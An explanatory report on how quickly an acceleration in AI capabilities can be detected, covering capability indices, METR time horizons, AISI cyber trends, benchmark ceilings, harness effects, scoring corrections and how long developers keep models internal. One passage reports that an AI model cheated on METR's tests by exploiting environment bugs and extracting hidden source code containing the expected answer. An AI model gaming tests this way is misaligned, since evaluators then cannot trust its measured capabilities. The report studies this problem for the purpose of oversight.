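| Time horizon, Epoch AI's later fit | October 2024 | 1.4 |

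The April date is puzzling because the most obvious cause, OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came in September 2024. The date may be early because the fitted line can bend once but cannot jump. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, the best-fitting line has to steepen before then to reach the new level. With growth rates of 8 and 15 points a year, a bend in April produces the same line from mid-September onwards as a jump of about 3 points at that time (own arithmetic). The same scores are therefore compatible with an acceleration in April and with a jump plus an acceleration in September.

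### Why it took twenty months to report

Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues reported the April 2024 break in December 2025, twenty months later. Statistical delay accounted for less than half of that time.

The scores in Epoch AI's table allow a rough replay of the alarm in the previous section's example (own arithmetic). With an error of 2 points, a single score 5 points above trend is enough to set off that alarm. The old trend of 8 points a year would have reached 133 to 137 points by mid-December 2024, depending on its assumed level in April. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.3, which is 5.5 to 9.5 points higher. The smaller o1-mini, released in September, was 2 to 6 points above trend and may or may not have set off the alarm.

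The evidence for an alarm was thus available about eight months after April 2024, or three months after September if the change came then. For comparison, the cube-root rule gives about seven months for an acceleration of this size with seven readings a year. It took another twelve months to detect the change because nobody had yet built the index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch post published shortly before the paper, lists "potentially revealing changes in the pace of progress" among the index's purposes. METR had its measure ready sooner and reported a possible speed-up in March 2025, three months after o1.

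The replay makes the task look easier than it was, because later benchmarks helped determine the scores and the timing of the change is already known. A fit made in December 2024 would have had fewer benchmarks connecting old models with new ones. Later revisions have been small, though; the score of o1 moved by 0.4 points between the December 2025 table and one from September 2026.

Ho and colleagues made one such comparison by fitting a line to the frontier models released before September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The projection was slightly too low. They chose that date because they knew that reasoning models arrived soon after it. A stricter test would rerun the detector month by month, using only the scores available at each point, and count the false alarms. The paper does not do this, so its 2024 result shows that the method can find a past acceleration, but not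 how soon it would have found it.

Detecting the next acceleration should not require another year of building the tool, since the index now exists and Epoch AI updates it regularly. The twenty months are therefore a poor guide to how long detection will take next time.

### Did everything speed up?

After finding a bend in one measure, a monitor still has to check whether it appears in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. To choose between them, it fitted each curve to the early part of the record, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to follow noise predicts poorly, so this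 test guards against false alarms better than a single fit to the whole record.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines fit all three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. This supports the view that 2024 brought both a jump in level and an acceleration. But other curves fit any single measure nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A year and a half after the first reasoning models, the data were therefore still insufficient to distinguish a single change of pace from growth that keeps accelerating, the problem that Li and colleagues studied in theory.

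If developers release models more often, with a smaller improvement each time, the record contains more new highs in the same period, and some methods will wrongly register this as faster progress. To check for this, Epoch AI tested its results against daily values interpolated between releases, and the results held.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a change.

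The three measures that did show faster progress focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. An alarm on any of these measures could therefore be right about the tested skills but reveal little about others, such as judgement in choosing research projects. Because the three measures test similar skills, their agreement is also weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent measures would be.

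### AISI's doubling times for cyberattack tasks

The UK's AISI had to revise its trend for AI cyberattack capabilities while progress continued. AISI measures a time horizon like METR's, but for security tasks and mostly at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, said it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a new, faster pace.

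The revision from eight months to 4.7 raises the horizon's implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year (own arithmetic). The faster trend, as AISI later dated it, had already been running for about a year when the institute arrived at eight months. AISI does not say what period the earlier estimate covered, and it had even fewer models then, so part of the change may come from different data and not from faster progress. Still, anyone who used the eight-month figure to plan in late 2025 would have badly underestimated the horizon within a year. The February estimate was internal, so AISI itself added about three months to the delay before the public learned of it.

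AISI also recalculated its 4.7-month estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but errors in the tasks could still bias it because they affect every model. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, few of these have timings from actual people, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The results were therefore enough to show that both models were above the old trend, but not how far above.

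AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because without the limit success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what the newest ones can do. AISI notes that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit may also understate an acceleration.

The same post shows how little one new model can change a fitted trend. AISI calculated the doubling time from METR's results on software tasks and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. A monitor that waits for the doubling time to change will detect a break late. Comparing each new model with the trend predicted beforehand, as CUSUM does, can detect a break sooner from the same data.

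### Did Mythos Preview mark an acceleration?

In April 2026, Anthropic's own chart could not show whether progress had sped up, because the steepest version of the new trend ran through only two models. Benjamin Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared two readings that seemed to conflict. The model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outsiders estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161, which was in line with the trend since 2024.

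However, Epoch AI had not published a score for the model, and outsiders had produced the second figure by converting Anthropic's to the other scale. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that both readings rest on the same Anthropic data. Todd adds that Anthropic seems to have anchored its index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make its numbers too high.

Much of the remaining conflict arises because Anthropic's chart compares the model with earlier Anthropic models, while the ECI frontier compares it with the best model from any company. In November 2025, Epoch AI's table had Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, at 154.0. A company that closes such a gap speeds up relative to its own past even if the frontier does not. Closing a 4-point gap within a year would raise annual growth from 15 points to 19, a factor of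 about 1.3 (own arithmetic, ignoring the wide error bars on both scores). This could explain part of the bend in Anthropic's chart, but not a doubling of the growth rate.

Todd considered two explanations most plausible. One was catching up or chance, and the other was an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. He was sceptical that AI assistance had caused the jump. Anthropic's researchers reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, but he preferred an outside estimate of about 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. He could not rule out an acceleration, though, and named results that would help to decide, including METR's measurement of the model and the scores of the next one or two major releases.

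These tests had mixed results. METR's reading was beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. The public frontier on the ECI showed no further break. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described it as a straight line, rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Someone monitoring only this series would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

In November 2026, data from inside Anthropic supported the opposite conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the scores of unreleased models. Its main finding, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on the company's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is a factor of about two on well-specified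 tasks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 possible.

Including the unreleased models changed the interpretation more than the estimated factor. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which used fewer of them, had given a factor of 1.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The later internal models continue along the steeper line, which a one-off jump would not produce. Most outsiders did not have this data, which could distinguish a jump from an acceleration.

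The result is far from certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The growth rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

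If METR's central estimate is right, confirmation came thirteen months after the change began, although the first hint appeared in Anthropic's chart after about six. Ho and colleagues' detector would not have flagged the final figure either, since 1.9 is below its threshold of 2.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that such indices track what matters. He cites OpenAI's data on research work inside the company, where the length of task that AI systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. His evidence comes from a different company and covers four months, so it does not directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Naam and METR could both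 be right if progress has sped up more on well-specified tasks than on the untidy work of research. Progress on that untidy work is probably more important for the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, and none of the public trend charts measures it.

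## How tests can hide a jump or invent one

Even on the well-specified tasks that the trend charts cover, a bend in the data may come from the test rather than the models. A test can run out of hard tasks, testers can change how they run or score it, and some of its questions may be wrong. Any of these can delay the detection of a real jump or cause a false alarm.

### When the hardest tasks run out

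METR's notice that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable comes from the make-up of its test suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none exceeds 30 hours, as METR (2026) notes in a post on its statistical methods. Written out, the curve that METR fits is:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on METR's chart in March 2026, the published figures imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on a 20-hour task 47% of the time, and one with a 32-hour horizon would succeed 57% of the time. Doubling the horizon adds about half a success on the five longest tasks, and about three on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (own arithmetic).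 Chance differences in which tasks suit a model can shift the number of successes by nearly as much.

If a model solves almost all of the longest tasks, the data put almost no upper limit on its horizon. METR can then give only a lower bound, such as the "at least 16 hours" it reported for Mythos Preview. A model with a 200-hour horizon might have received the same label.

A test's ceiling can prevent an alarm from going off. The earlier worked example had a jump of 5 ECI points (roughly a doubling of the time horizon, by Ho and colleagues' conversion), an error of 2 points and an alarm threshold of 3 log units. Suppose that the test's ceiling is level with the old trend when the first model after the jump arrives. That model will almost certainly reach the ceiling, but a model on the old trend would have done so half the time. The reading therefore adds only 0.7 log units, compared with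 an average of 3.1 for an exact score. When the next model arrives, ordinary growth has carried the old trend 2 points past the ceiling, so the reading adds only 0.17. Later models add almost nothing. The total never reaches 0.9, so the alarm never goes off (own arithmetic). If the ceiling had started 3 points above the old trend, two models at the ceiling would have been enough to set it off.

### What counts as a success

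In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts. The last column of the table compares each result with a trend value of about 25 hours (own arithmetic), which assumes that the horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February.

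| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Position relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 | about 5 months behind |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 | about 6 months ahead |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given | more than a year ahead |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This helps avoid false alarms but can delay a real one, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If newer models cheat more often, the rule will also make the trend look flatter than it is. Counting cheating as success can cause a false alarm, although finding an exploit is also a skill, and in cybersecurity it may be the one that matters. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

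METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That seems sensible for one model, but a monitor that uses the old trend to interpret an ambiguous reading cannot also use that reading to check whether the trend still holds.

### The software around the model

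An AI model needs software, often called a harness, to pass it information, give it tools and manage what it remembers. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goals. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

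| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

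Mixing the two setups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, the mixed comparison makes the improvement look about three times as large. Using the adapter's 98.6% instead of its 99.9% reduces the factor to a little over two (own arithmetic). A difference of 1.3 percentage points near the ceiling can therefore look like a large gain in capability.

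Keeping the same harness for years avoids this error but can hide what models can do. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that let the older Claude Opus 5 clear every level, up from a score of 30.2%. Given better software, an earlier model could therefore do part of what seemed new in Astra. A monitor using only the standard harness would have learned this late. AISI's fixed token limit involves the same trade-off.

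### Corrections and faulty questions

Published scores can also change. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data lie on tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and the estimated horizon is too long. For weak models, the estimated horizon was too short. Correcting the error lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months (own arithmetic). The error made progress look faster than it was, so it could have contributed to a false alarm.

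The choice among defensible methods matters even more than the mistake did. METR tried several methods on Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to this choice because it is near the end of the task range.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
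| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though it is credited with extra successes. This happens because a few failures on trivial tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and removing them lets it fall more steeply. The adjustments for task length are very uncertain, but METR thinks most of its longest tasks probably take less time than it has assumed, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Overestimated task lengths would inflate horizons at the top of the range, where a monitor would look for a jump.

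Changing the tasks has a similar effect. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it also re-estimated older models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days. Measured progress became more than a fifth faster, although none of the models had changed. A monitor that kept the old values for old models and used the new suite only for new ones would have seen a break in the data at the switch.

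Faulty questions can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84% (own arithmetic). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the accepted solution can pass even a flawed test, so the benchmark can hide real progress and later show gains that come only from memorization.

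Correcting a benchmark can itself make scores jump. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Not every error makes the official answer wrong, but if a fifth of the official answers had been wrong, the score of a model able to solve half the problems would have risen from 40% to 50% on the day of the correction without the model improving.

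The figures in a launch announcement may change within a day. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra post after publication. A competitor's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model snapshot, the harness and the run.

### Does capability have a unit?

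Even a perfect test would not give capability a natural unit. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Time horizons have a unit, but the choice between hours and doublings matters just as much. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. In hours, that step was larger than all previous progress combined. In doublings, it was 1.3, or about five months' worth of progress. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but they can disagree about whether progress accelerated, because that depends on the size of the steps.

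*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that the scoring method often produces the sudden jump. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden gains became gradual.

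*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction had improved to a certain level and only then rose, even with scores that gave partial credit. The way tests are scored explains many sudden gains, but probably not all of them.

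An all-or-nothing score may be the right measure when only complete success matters. An attack on a computer network that completes 31 of 32 steps has still failed, so a steady gain in reliability per step can cause a sudden change in what attackers can do. Partial credit is more useful as an early warning, because it starts to rise while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero.

The objection about units is also weaker against abrupt changes than against gradual ones. Let *C* be capability on one scale and *f*(*C*) the same capability on another. If growth in *C* changes suddenly from *v*₁ to *v*₂, then by the chain rule

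slope before = f′(C) × v₁ and slope after = f′(C) × v₂

At the moment of the change, *f*′(*C*) is the same in both expressions, so the ratio of the slopes is *v*₂/*v*₁ on either scale. A sudden doubling of growth is therefore a doubling on every smooth scale, and a jump in level is always a jump. Gradual acceleration, however, depends on the scale, because steady growth on one scale can curve upwards on another. A feedback loop in AI research would probably look gradual, so the choice of scale matters most for changes like its onset.

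A scale may not be smooth either. Both the ECI and METR's suite combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the fit allows for, steady progress will seem to speed up once the best models reach them. That could explain part of the 2024 break, since testers introduced many harder reasoning tasks at about the time developers introduced reasoning models.

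The usual reply is that measures built in different ways agree. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures, and a fault in one test would be unlikely to bend the trends in the others at about the same time. Epoch AI also took the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting, so ordinary doubling did not count as acceleration. METR (2026), a note on its measure's limits, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, yet METR found similar exponential trends across domains. This agreement is some evidence that the 2024 change was real, but it would be stronger evidence if the measures did not share the same switch to harder reasoning tests. WeirdML, which has no such switch, is the one measure that showed no acceleration, though its early data are sparse.

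### What a monitor can do

The remedy for a ceiling is to have harder tasks ready before models reach it. METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026, more than six months after its notice about the 16-hour limit. For most of that time, a jump could have occurred without METR's public chart showing its size. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

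To measure a 5-point jump with a 3-point margin for error, a monitor needs tasks about three and a half times as long as the current horizon, or about 140 hours for a 40-hour horizon (own arithmetic, from Ho and colleagues' conversion). Paying people to complete many such tasks would be slow and expensive, so suites of longer tasks will probably depend more on estimated completion times. METR's earlier analysis found that four fifths of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which leaves a lot of room for error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the title of the post that accompanied the new suite, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

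Tasks can also be too hard for current models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If every model scores zero, the test cannot show whether models are getting closer to success. A reserve of tasks therefore needs a range of difficulty, and partial credit where the work allows it.

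Whenever the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule changes, the monitor should rerun several older models under the new setup. If their scores rise as much as the newest model's, the setup explains the gain. It also helps to keep full records of every attempt, because the monitor can then apply a new rule on cheating by rescoring those records, without rerunning the models. ARC Prize plans to publish results for both of its harnesses from now on, which will let readers compare models under either one.

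Monitors should report results as ranges that cover random error and the reasonable ways of scoring and fitting. METR advises against reading much into whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A practical rule would be to investigate when any reasonable analysis exceeds the alarm threshold, and to raise the alarm only when all of them do. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have prompted an investigation but no alarm. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is large under either harness, but it is on one benchmark, and the ECI frontier stayed on its existing trend.

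## Observed delays between a capability and its disclosure

Outsiders learn nothing from even a perfect test until they see its result. The worked example in ECI points assumed a three-month delay. Recorded delays range from a few days to about ten months, but dates are public for only a few models, and the delays aren't all measured from the same starting point.

### Seven dated cases

| Case | First known inside | First results published | Added to METR's chart | General release |
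|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2025 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's first reasoning models (o1) | by November 2023 (press reports) | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2024 |
| o3 | unknown | December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | by July 2025 | July 2025 | no | not by late August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | at least three weeks before release | August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | August 2025 |
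| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | none |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | by September 2026 | September 2026 | no | not by 6 October 2026 |

METR's chart did not exist before March 2025, which explains the late dates for GPT-4 and o1.

The length of GPT-4's disclosure delay depends on where one starts counting. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck Shlegeris, 2026), a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's own account of six months of internal use and safety testing. Six months is probably closer to the true delay, since staff have to work with a new model for a while before they know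 what it can do.

The ten-month delay for o1 is the longest in the table and the least certain. In November 2023 news reports described an OpenAI project called Q*, and Shlegeris counts from then to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. But OpenAI may have known in November 2023 that the method worked and not had a model as strong as o1 until much later. Monitors who read the reports had no score to compare with a trend, but Shiryaev's rule can still use such reports as weak evidence. If they are twice as common when a developer has an undisclosed jump as when it has none, one report raises a 10% probability of a jump to 18% (own arithmetic).

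Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, and cite METR's three weeks of testing before GPT-5's release as an example. That figure is not comparable to GPT-4's six months, which is how long OpenAI had the model before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer than METR did. The 42 days for Mythos Preview are better evidence of a shorter delay, although they come from a different company.

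There is no figure for most other models. The updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that their developers also appear to have used before release. Delaney and colleagues say that the exact length of this period is often unknown. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and he did not make clear which he meant, so the time from training to release could be anywhere from two to nine months.

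### Results before release

For GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI published its results and released the model at the same time. Since then, developers have repeatedly published results for models that the public could not use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to *Under the Radar* (2026), an article from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that another model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney wrote in their essay *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) that OpenAI would not release it for months. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so the result was only days old when OpenAI announced it, though staff may have known for longer how strong the model was.

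Mythos Preview is the most extreme of these cases. Anthropic says this was the first time it published a system card for a model without making that model generally available. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Mythos Preview as evidence that developers can report on internal models in detail. A monitor that counted only generally available models would have registered o3 four months late and would have missed Mythos Preview entirely.

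Publishing results ends the disclosure delay for the tests that the developer chose to report, but unlike access to the model, it doesn't let outside monitors run a different test, try another harness or check for cheating.

Mathematics is a partial exception. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can verify them without access to the model. A correct proof shows that at least one attempt succeeded, but not how often the model succeeds or how much people helped.

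METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and had data on the model five to ten weeks before its readers did. Anthropic's own publications could be out of date almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in its February 2026 risk report, but the company gave its staff access to Mythos Preview that same month.

### Which cases are missing

The table includes only capabilities that outsiders have heard about. If a developer has secretly used a model for eight months, that model would be the most important entry, but it is missing. Such omissions can greatly understate the average delay, even if every capability is eventually disclosed. If the industry gains two notable capabilities each month and discloses one after a month and the other after nine months, the true average delay is five months. An observer looking back over the past year will know of about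 11 of the 12 quickly disclosed capabilities but only 3 of the 12 slowly disclosed ones, and will calculate an average delay of 2.7 months (own arithmetic).

This also makes recent delays look shorter than older ones. A seven-month delay that began in August 2022 has been known for years, but one that began in July 2026 would not become public until February 2027. This effect could account for part of the apparent shortening since GPT-4.

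The older cases are biased in the other direction, toward long delays. People remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because OpenAI kept a striking capability to itself for a long time. Models that went from training to release in a few weeks rarely appear in lists of such cases.

Six of the seven cases are from OpenAI and one is from Anthropic. None are from Google, Meta or xAI, although nothing suggests that they disclose faster. The America First Policy Institute points to a more extreme case, Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, so outsiders cannot estimate its delay.

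A longer list would not solve the problem if it depended on what developers choose to reveal. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled how long outside testers had access to models before release. An AI model did the research, with spot checks. Many developers had used outside testers without saying for how long, so miclchen warns that the listed cases may not be typical.

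A list of models also omits capabilities that a developer gets from a model it has already released. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed whenever the developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. They note that running a model with more computing power can raise its effective capabilities considerably. A developer could thus get more capability from a model than its customers do, and this difference would not show up in release dates.

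### Estimates of the inside lead

Shlegeris gives the most explicit estimate of how far ahead insiders are. He would value the access to private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company as much as a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn about 2.5 months later. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he says he would like to see a proper survey.

The 2.5-month estimate reflects the value of all information that could help AI development go well, not only information about capabilities. Shlegeris considers the most important part to be how companies train their models to behave safely and prevent misuse. He doubts that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies usually release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He considers the disclosure of Mythos Preview fairly quick, although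 he puts the delay at one month rather than six weeks. For someone with his contacts, the average delay before a capability is disclosed is therefore probably shorter than 2.5 months.

Shlegeris often talks to company researchers and hears industry rumours, so a government office that relies on published documents would be further behind than he is. The employee in his comparison would be somewhat more than halfway between him and the chief executive, so company leaders are further ahead still. That employee would learn of a jump at a competitor no sooner than Shlegeris does, except through rumours.

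The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The article does not explain how it reached this figure or exactly what it measures. It could mean that a new model typically spends two months inside a company before outsiders learn of it, or that the best hidden model is always two months ahead. These can differ considerably, since a company that finishes a new model every four months and discloses each one after two has a hidden model only half of the time. The figure is in line with the 42 days for Mythos Preview and Shlegeris's 2.5 months, but it provides little independent support for either because the article gives no method.

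Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that every major model "spends months" inside its company before release, and that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen. They gave no overall figure for the delay. They were writing about release, and developers often publish results earlier, so outsiders may know about a model well before they can use it. In the 2026 paper on risk reporting, Delaney and coauthors put the internal period at "weeks or months" and said it had become shorter. Neither text supports the idea of a large, permanent hidden lead.

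At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a lead of 2 to 2.5 months amounts to 2.3 to 2.9 points (own arithmetic), slightly less than the three-point margin of error on a single model's score. A monitor given access to the best internal model therefore might not be able to tell from one score that the model was ahead of the public frontier, unless the model was a sudden jump in capability.

The earlier worked example gave an accumulation delay of 4.3 months for an acceleration, with seven readings a year. Adding a disclosure delay of 42 days would bring the alarm after 5.7 months, and adding GPT-4's seven months would bring it after 11.3 (own arithmetic). At current disclosure delays, the small number of frontier models delays the alarm more than secrecy does, but secrecy would become the larger cause if disclosure delays returned to those of 2022.

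### Why competition shortens the delay

Some delay is unavoidable because companies have weeks of work to do before they release a model. The America First Policy Institute lists tasks such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, building systems that run it more cheaply and improving its performance on important tasks. A developer that waits longer does so by choice and risks falling behind competitors.

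About seven new frontier models come out each year, so a new record is set roughly every seven weeks. A developer that held back a leading model for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would on average see four new records in that time (own arithmetic), and its model would probably no longer be the best when it came out. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Shlegeris likewise thinks OpenAI is no longer in a position to hold back a leading model for seven months.

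A company with a clear lead would have more freedom to delay release. Waiting a month uses up half of its time with the best model on the market if its competitors are two months behind, but only a twelfth if they are a year behind. While it waits, it can use the model for its own AI research, and its competitors have to work with weaker ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best able to extend its lead, and argues that companies may increasingly cut back outside access for this reason. Another reason to delay is that release lets competitors train their own models on the new model's outputs, which is known as distillation.

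*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. Monitors testing the cheaper models would then measure only part of the company's capabilities, and the gap between the internal and released models could grow even if the time between releases stayed the same.

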